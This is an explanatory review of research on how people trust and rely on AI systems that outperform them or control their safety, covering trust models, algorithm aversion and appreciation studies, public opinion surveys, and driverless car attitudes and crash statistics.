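# Living alongside AI systems that outthink people or hold their lives in their hands

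## What is the question, and what evidence could answer it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that use algorithms or statistical models to do tasks or make decisions that usually take human intelligence. Some AI systems now do these tasks better than their users, and some make decisions that people's lives depend on. Social psychologists study how people see and treat machines, human-factors researchers study how pilots, drivers and doctors work with them, and philosophers ask under what conditions people should depend on them. Much of this research is older than today's AI systems. Engineers were already writing about trust in automated machinery in the 1970s.

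The question covers two different situations. In the first, a woman inherits a flat abroad and asks a chatbot which country will tax the sale. The chatbot cites a treaty article and gives a calculation, and she can't tell whether either is right. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* that a person needs some knowledge of a field to judge whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) has answered even roughly correctly. In the second, a man rides in a driverless car. He has driven for thirty years and would notice if the car took a bend badly, but he couldn't correct it because he has no steering wheel or brake.

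For the woman, the chatbot is a more capable system, meaning one that outperforms the person dealing with it at the task in question. A tax lawyer might find the same chatbot mediocre. Its mistakes won't physically harm her, and she can get a second opinion before she signs anything. The man is physically dependent on the car, because his safety rests on what it does until it stops, whether or not it drives better than he would.

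People can depend on a machine for their physical safety even when it does not outthink them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, recounts the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The crew had left navigation to an automated system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also depend on a system that does outthink them, as when a hospital system sets a drug dose by a method that no doctor on the ward can follow.

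"Can people live with this?" combines three questions. The first is whether people can bear the situation, going about their lives without lasting fear or humiliation. The second is whether they judge well in it, relying on the machine when it is right and catching it when it is wrong. The third is whether they ought to accept it. The officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have borne their situation easily for a day, but they judged badly throughout. Even if the answer to the first two questions is yes, the third remains open. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's AI system that could teach and grade as well as human teachers. Pupils and parents might be comfortable with it and right about its quality, but that would not show that schools should use it in place of teachers. One remaining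 worry is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Experiments can inform the question of whether people ought to accept the situation, but answering it takes moral argument.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most psychological work on trust in machines borrows from a model of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. They distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. A boss who always punishes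 the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust her with bad news. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative, so riding in a driverless taxi late at night may not show trust if the city has no other taxis at that hour.

On this model, three qualities make a party seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a technician with an analysis but not with a phone call to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable, so a party devoted only to profit lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle. The qualities vary separately. A mentor may have a fine record and great skill but no attachment to a particular junior, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. The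 woman with the tax question may likewise have good reason to believe in the chatbot's ability while knowing little about the motives behind it. Powers and colleagues note that investors in commercial chatbots expect a return, in money or influence, and that people easily substitute trust in a product for trust in its maker, or the reverse. Later psychologists similarly distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system is competent, from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and means well.

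Lee and See applied the model to automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They replace ability with performance, which is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Integrity becomes process, which is whether the way the machine works suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is what the designers built the machine for and whether people are using it for that.

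Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one thinks of it. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller, for example, may lack the time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system more than their stated trust would suggest. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

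A system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make it deserve trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is at the task. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Calibration alone is a coarse standard, so they add resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on treaty law and arithmetic shows low specificity and may be badly wrong about one of them.

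Calibration should become harder as the gap in ability widens. The man in the car can compare its braking with his own, but the woman has no such comparison and must rely on the system's record, the word of people who can check it, or the manner of the answer. Manner is a poor guide because, as Powers and colleagues warn, a language model can present worthless content in authoritative prose.

### The dispute over trusting machines

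Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition of trust for a party that the trusting person perceives as acting by choice. Many philosophers think that machines do not act by choice, and that people can therefore rely on them but cannot trust them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that when A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. AI systems can meet these conditions in the role of B. But A must also be liable to feel betrayed if B fails, and must believe that B is acting out of goodwill towards A or out of a commitment that B ought to honour. Ryan argues that AI systems fail both of these tests because they have no emotions from which goodwill could come and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. AI does satisfy a thinner "rational" account of trust, which requires only a prediction that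 B will perform, but Ryan regards that account as a description of reliance, not trust.

Ryan also fears that the term "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group adopted as its goal in 2019, moves responsibility away from the people who develop and use the systems. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting an AI tool" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

Defenders of ordinary usage reply that people regularly think of themselves as trusting artefacts. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to philosophical critics, gives the example of someone who trusts her own well-maintained car but distrusts her neighbour's battered one. Anyone who says she merely relies on her own car has to explain why nearly everyone is mistaken about such a common attitude. Everett and colleagues report a study in which participants found it natural and sensible to talk of trusting an AI system,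 but odd to talk of trusting the moon or a number.

Ryan could fully accept that result. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had already proposed that people place a "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social others, and Ryan's answer is that they do, and that they misplace it. The disagreement is over whether common usage settles what trust is, or whether trust makes sense only towards something capable of betrayal. This matters little for what people can bear and how well they judge, because misplaced trust affects behaviour as much as any other kind. It matters more to the question of acceptance. If the passenger cannot strictly speaking trust the car, he is trusting a company, and he should examine the company's conduct. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, on the ground that general AI was still speculative in 2020. Present chatbots deal with almost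 any subject, but breadth by itself doesn't give them goodwill or make them accountable.

### Computers as social actors

The evidence that people treat machines as social partners goes back to the desktop computer. In an experiment that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1994, a computer gave students facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students then rated the session on the same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. The first group gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on the researchers' index, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when that colleague asks. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on this and more than thirty other studies to argue that people automatically respond socially to computers, even though they believe it makes no sense. They proposed that the brain never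 evolved a separate way of handling machines that behave socially, because for nearly all of human history only people behaved that way. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people even applied gender stereotypes to computers.

If that explanation were right, the experiment should give the same result thirty years later. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, whereas the original comparison had about ten in each group. Ratings averaged 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it. She also mentions another possible explanation, that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite in both rooms. The figures are consistent with this, since both groups scored about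 as high as the polite group of 1994, though ratings by Dutch participants in 2022 and Stanford students decades earlier are not strictly comparable.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect still holds for chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give far stronger social cues. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) notes that users already credit language models with mental states, including emotions and consciousness. But people may not apply the same rules to machines as they do to each other. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports on two games in which one party divides money with another. People thought that a language model dividing money on someone's behalf should be neither ungenerous nor too generous,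 a different standard from the one they set for human agents. They did not object to a model that enforced fairness when responding to other players' offers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

As of December 2026, AI systems surpass most people at many kinds of thinking and the best experts at some tasks. Most people either use AI applications or have a general idea of what they can do, according to Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* (August 2026). AI abilities are still growing fast. There is therefore plenty of evidence about life with present systems, but any claim about life with far more capable ones is an inference.

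Laboratory experiments are the best way to find causes, because researchers can assign people to conditions at random and change one thing at a time. To imitate a wide gap in ability, researchers can ask questions beyond the participants' knowledge, supply a machine's answers, and count how often people accept the wrong ones. This method requires researchers to know the correct answers, so it fails when a machine works on problems whose answers no researcher knows. Stakes in the laboratory are also usually low, and some measures designed for people do not work well with machines. In the trust game, for instance, one player sends money to a second, who decides how much to send back. The game loses much of its meaning when the second player is an AI system because, as Everett and colleagues observe, AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. Findings may also become outdated, as the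 politeness effect perhaps did, because the machines studied even a decade ago had little in common with present-day chatbots.

Surveys reach many more people. Everett and colleagues describe a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, and trust was higher in healthcare than in managing staff. Such surveys measure attitudes, which predict reliance imperfectly. Reeves and Nass also noted that people cannot report responses they do not know they have. A survey about machines that do not yet exist measures hopes and fears, which may matter politically but are weak evidence of how people would behave. Public posts are not shaped by a pollster's wording, and they allow comparison over time. Drexel University researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts written since 2022 and found lasting division over whether to trust generative AI. However,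 people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of the public.

Records of use show what people did when something of their own was at stake, which makes them the natural check on surveys. They can also reveal slow changes that a one-hour experiment would miss. But they don't show why people acted as they did. A worker may follow a system's advice because she trusts it, because her employer requires it, or because she is tired. Everett and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against reading use as a sign of public trust or acceptance. The records also omit people who refuse to use a system.

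Some fields have already gone through this change. People could still beat chess programs in the early 1990s, but for many years now the programs have been stronger than any human player. Chess therefore shows how a community responds over a generation to being surpassed, which no laboratory study can show. Ships and aircraft provide a similarly long record of people depending on machines for their physical safety. Each example covers only part of the problem. Chess engines have no power over anyone's life, and both players can verify the result of every game. Autopilots are responsible for people's lives, but they do not argue with pilots or give them personal advice.

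The richest evidence about living with a party that is much stronger, knows more and has its own purposes comes from people's relationships with employers, doctors and rulers. Psychologists have studied such relationships for decades, and the gap in power can be very large. The weakness of this evidence is that it may not apply to machines. A human superior can be shamed, sued or dismissed, and much apparent trust between people rests on such controls, as Mayer and colleagues' example of the punishing manager suggests. Tests designed for relationships between people can also fail to work with machines. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness for use with robots, changing the setting and materials to suit, but participants still treated the robots less considerately than people treat one another. Findings about human power are best treated as predictions about powerful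 machines, to be tested on the machines that exist.

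## When do people prefer a machine's judgement to a person's?

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Experts met such results with disbelief, and many researchers concluded that people don't like taking advice from machines. Two sets of experiments, published in 2015 and 2019, tested that conclusion, and their results seemed to contradict each other. Both are dated because they used simple statistical methods rather than present-day AI, but later research starts from them.

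### Before and after the first mistake

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Participants read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to make its own predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, or saw both sets, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

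In forecasting experiments, people were less likely to choose a model over their own judgement after watching it work, even though it forecast better than they did. This preference for a person's judgement over a machine's is called algorithm aversion. The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Among those who had watched it, average confidence in the model was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Watching the model also put people off in a task about airline traffic, where they made nearly twice as much error as it did. In *Overcoming Algorithm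 Aversion*, however, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something different. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of other people. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved:

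weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that the same advice moved people further if they believed an algorithm had produced it rather than a group of people, and called this algorithm appreciation. Someone who guesses 143, hears 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In one experiment, the average weight was 0.45 for advice participants thought came from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice they thought came from people. Participants also favoured the algorithm when predicting the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected the opposite.

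The results conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the 2019 experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen no forecasts, and Logg and colleagues point out that this group either preferred the model or was indifferent. Together, the two papers suggest that people start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it quickly when one errs. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls especially fast when a machine fails at something people consider easy. This is a problem for present-day AI, which can do graduate-level mathematics and still make mistakes that a child would notice.

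The choice also depends on how highly people rate their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues let participants stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate or a stranger's, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate. Expertise made people less receptive. A group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had listened to the algorithm. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, which would make people ignore a good human adviser as well.

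Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another way to reconcile the findings: people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. The bonus experiment doesn't fit this well, because most participants chose the algorithm even when deciding about their own money.

### What the task seems to need

Timing can't explain why people object to some uses of AI before they have seen any mistakes. The most useful work on this is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 442 results from 163 earlier studies, including the experiments of 2015 and 2019, with 82,078 participants in total. Every study compared people's responses to AI with their responses to a human doing the same job.

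Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they think AI is more capable at the task and think the task doesn't call for personal treatment, meaning attention to what is particular about the individual. Where both conditions held, people did prefer AI, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Everywhere else they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63). This means that if one person rated an AI system and another rated a human in its place, the AI would get the higher rating roughly 58% of the time where both conditions held and 36% of the time elsewhere.

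The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below leave out eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI. The last column gives the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would be expected to fall 80% of the time.

| Kind of task | Average preference | 95% confidence interval | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
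| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.54 to −0.32 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.47 to −0.25 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −0.64 to −0.31 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Greater capability did not make people view AI more favourably where they wanted personal treatment. But the ranges in the last column are wide, so the framework predicts single cases poorly even though it describes averages well. A new study could easily find a mild preference for humans even in contexts that generally favour AI.

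Qin and colleagues also tested whether classifying tasks as analytical or emotional predicted where people would prefer AI. It did not, so an emotional subject is apparently not enough to make people want a human. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people sometimes prefer a human because they want to see themselves as unique and feel that AI works by rote and cannot grasp their circumstances.

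Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, which Lu attributes to less fear of being replaced, and when each participant judged either an AI system or a human rather than both. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

### A tumour and a marriage

The framework predicts that people will prefer an AI system to a doctor for measuring how much a tumour has grown between two scans. Most people would probably accept that a machine can measure more precisely, and see no need for the measurement to be tailored to them. For advice on whether to leave a marriage, the framework predicts that people will prefer a wise friend to a chatbot. The answer depends on the history of two particular people, and many would doubt that a machine understands marriage better than the friend does.

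The people who operate an AI system can welcome it when the people it affects do not, because the two groups may disagree about whether a task is personal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* lists skin cancer diagnosis among the tasks that AI does at least as well as people. People are still reluctant to hand it over because they regard it as personal. A radiologist may think of a tumour as something to measure, while the patient thinks of it as her own illness. MIT Sloan makes a similar point about hiring, where a recruiter may think of ranking CVs as impersonal sorting, while the applicants think of their applications as very personal.

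A group of coders, not the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI was in each context and how much personal treatment the task needed. The analysis shows that people's preferences follow the coders' ratings, but it does not quite show that each person weighs capability and personal treatment when deciding.

As people come to see AI as better at impersonal tasks, such as checking accounts or forecasting sales, they should come to prefer it, with setbacks whenever it makes a conspicuous mistake. For personal tasks, the effect of better AI depends on why people want personal treatment. If they want advice that fits their circumstances and doubt that a machine can give it, their resistance should fade as they meet systems that remember what they said last month and ask sensible questions about it. But if they want recognition from another human being who could have been indifferent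 to them and was not, no improvement in the machine would provide it.

The meta-analysis can't settle this, because its most recent articles date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Almost none of the participants had talked to a machine that could hold a long conversation about their lives. Newer surveys of use give some support to the first explanation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 20% of American adults used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, both of which are personal matters. However, chatbots are also free and available at any hour, so using one doesn't show that people would choose it over a doctor or a friend who was equally easy to reach.

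Preferring a human is not always a mistake. Participants who bet against the better forecasting model made a mistake by their own standards, because they lost money. But a job applicant who wants a human to read her application may know that the software is more accurate. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns against treating all resistance as irrational, since some of it expresses principled concern for agency or dignity. He also finds that people rely on AI selectively, rather than generally avoiding it or deferring to it. That fits with *In Praise of Computation*, in which people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, and many others did not move.

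### Competence and good intentions

Someone who wants advice about a marriage needs to believe that the adviser is competent (performance trust) and also honest and well-meaning (moral trust). Everett and colleagues divide moral trust into whether a system is ethical (it follows moral norms and tries to do good) and whether it is sincere (it is genuine in what it says). Sincerity was rarely an issue with older machines such as thermostats, but it matters with chatbots, which have a reputation for lying because they sometimes state falsehoods fluently.

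Performance trust and moral trust often rise together, but they don't have to, since a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or well-intentioned but unreliable. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. These might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. In a study of 20 AI systems, signs of good performance predicted overall trust better than signs of morality did for a system such as Google Maps, while the reverse was true for killer drones.

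Greater confidence in a system's ability might also reduce trust in its motives. A badly motivated adviser can do more harm if it is skilled, and its manipulation is harder to spot. A person who becomes convinced that a system is brilliant therefore has more reason to ask what it is for, which they can't infer from its brilliance.

Self-interest can also influence people's moral trust in AI. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people were less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they benefited from it. In a die-rolling task, people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm.

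### Distrusting the adviser and taking the advice

People's stated aversion to AI is strongest when it gives moral advice, as might be expected. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies in which 2,604 participants preferred human moral advisers to AI ones. They were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall, even at the expense of an individual. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* extended this research to 6,896 people in 12 countries and found that people distrust AI moral advisers but follow their advice anyway. Participants moved towards the AI's advice most when it was deontological, meaning that it appealed to duties and rules.

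*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found the same gap with everyday dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much.

People can distrust AI moral advice and still be influenced by it without being inconsistent, just as someone who distrusts a lawyer can still see that the lawyer is right. Landes and colleagues separate two ways in which advice can work. People may change their minds because the reasons convince them, which can improve their moral understanding, or because they defer to the adviser, which can stunt it. Low trust combined with high influence would not be a worry if only reasons persuaded people. But Everett and colleagues describe evidence that AI moral advice persuades people even without good reasons, as if they had decided that it seemed good enough, and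 in such cases their stated distrust does not protect them.

What people say about AI can overstate their reliance on it as well as understate it. Everett and colleagues note many situations in which people say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or see the risks as high. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour.

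### Rising use and a sour public mood

The same split appears across the United States. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly. About a quarter of adults use them every day. In the 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI but are also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society.

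The public has not grown fonder of AI as its use has spread, but whether opinion is still getting worse depends on the question. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share jumped from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has hardly moved since. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, the share who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose more steeply, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

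AI use has not risen steadily either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, taken a few months apart. The share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who said they used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The question covered AI in general, which people may not always notice they are using, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from Pew's question about chatbots.

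People who use AI a lot think better of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% were positive and 54% negative. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who already like it may use it more, and surveys of this kind can't separate the two. But 69% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, the same share as in the public at large.

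That last figure helps to explain why people use something they think badly of. The surveys mostly cover jobs, privacy and society, rather than whether a chatbot gave a useful answer yesterday. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said that they hurt it. But 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly. A person can consistently hold all these views if she believes that the tool works but that the people who control it are not looking after her interests. She then has performance trust without moral trust, though she distrusts the companies more than the machines.

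Opinions also vary by subject. Annenberg found that 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research and discovery, and 16% expected it to do harm. For children's safety online, 11% expected benefit and 61% expected harm. Surveys on driverless cars show a different pattern, because people are judging a machine that could kill them.

### Trust in different countries

Americans' trust in AI is somewhere in the middle by international standards. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Trust was also high in Singapore and Iraq, and low in Germany and Japan. Other international research has found more trust in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt.

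The reasons for this ranking are less clear. The reviewers suggest that countries differ in their tolerance of uncertainty, their acceptance of unequal power and their experience of automation. People's answers may also reflect how far they trust their governments to regulate AI. Qin and colleagues linked unemployment to weaker appreciation of AI, which would fit Spain but not Japan, where trust is low even though few people are out of work. Part of the variation may come from the surveys, since people in some countries choose high numbers more readily than people in others, and a question about trust may mean different things in different languages.

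Equal levels of trust can also have different causes. In one experiment that Everett and colleagues describe, Americans and Indians trusted AI about equally. Americans who felt that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about a person trusted it less, while Indians' attitudes depended more on how familiar they were with the algorithm. If this pattern holds more widely, people outside the rich Western countries where psychologists do much of their research may have less desire for personal treatment and be less resistant to AI in medicine or hiring.

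### Opinion and measured performance

Gallup has asked Americans to compare AI with people at particular tasks, including driving, giving medical and financial advice, recommending whom to hire and helping with homework. Americans still believed AI did worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, though the gap is slowly closing. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now consider it about equal. Homework was the only task for which the share who thought AI was better grew, from 26% to 29%.

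Measured performance has moved much further. MIT Sloan notes that AI already diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as people do. The comparison isn't exact, because Gallup's respondents may be picturing their own doctor, who knows them and can examine them, and a test of diagnosis doesn't measure those advantages. They may also be thinking of a free chatbot that once gave them a silly answer. Still, the public ranks AI below people at every task on the list, and is probably underrating it at some of them.

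According to Qin and colleagues, this matters because people respond to the capability they perceive. If patients believe that an AI system is worse than a doctor at reading scans, they won't prefer it even when it is better. Dietvorst and colleagues measured the bonuses people lost by rejecting a better algorithm, but patients who did the same would risk missed diagnoses. Yet a low opinion of AI doesn't reliably make people careful with it. One in five American adults already uses chatbots for medical advice, though most Americans think humans give better advice.

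## Will people trust a machine with their lives?

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of people depending on a machine for their physical safety. Pollsters have asked Americans about them for roughly ten years, and the cars have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare their crash rates with human drivers'.

### What Americans say about driverless cars

AAA, the American motoring club, regularly surveys drivers about self-driving vehicles. In early 2025, 61% were afraid to ride in one and 26% were unsure, InsideEVs reported. Only 13% would trust one, up from 9% the year before, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

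This fear has risen and fallen over the years. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% were afraid. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) described a rise from 63% to 73%, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Teslarati gives figures of 54% in 2021, 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023, and AAA's director of automotive research cited high-profile crashes in explaining the last increase. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it make a mistake. Hearing about a driverless car's mistake on the news may have the same effect.

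In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Americans aren't unusual in this. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

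### Does riding in one change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which covered 8,567 adults at about the same time, also included "somewhat comfortable" answers in its totals. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 72% of people who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never tried it.

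The difference in comfort between riders and non-riders doesn't show that a single ride cures most people of their fear, because people chose whether to ride. A person who is terrified of driverless cars will not book one, so nearly all riders must have been somewhat comfortable beforehand. Graduates, younger adults and people with high incomes are more comfortable with the cars in general, and the first two groups are also more likely to have ridden in one. In the Heartbeat survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, against 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65.

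Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, since few people choose where to live based on whether it has driverless taxis. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other cities. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those living where Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Parents in Waymo's areas were also more willing to let their children ride, though 70% still refused.

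Rides alone can't account for that 18-point gap. If one in ten residents had tried a driverless taxi, and a ride raised the chance of supporting them by 50 percentage points, the gap would be only five points. One in ten may be too high, because *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that just 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used one. The rest of the gap must come from seeing the cars and hearing about them from neighbours, or from existing differences between cities such as San Francisco and the rest of the country.

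National trends are another reason for caution. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined while the services were spreading. More recently, the share of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), eight months later. Riding in a driverless car probably reassures people, but the 51-point difference in the Heartbeat survey greatly exaggerates how much. A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and question everyone again a month later, though this would show nothing about people too frightened to volunteer.

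### The crash record

The most useful independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

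Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles and include every crash of the given kind, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

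Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo had about three. The company accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone. About 1.2 Americans die on the roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, too few for a reliable comparison.

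Some of the advantage comes from Waymo's cars often travelling empty between customers, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all American operators and found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so they accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag record is about as good as its injury record. Jang's result also concerns only how bad crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't affect the finding that crashes are less frequent.

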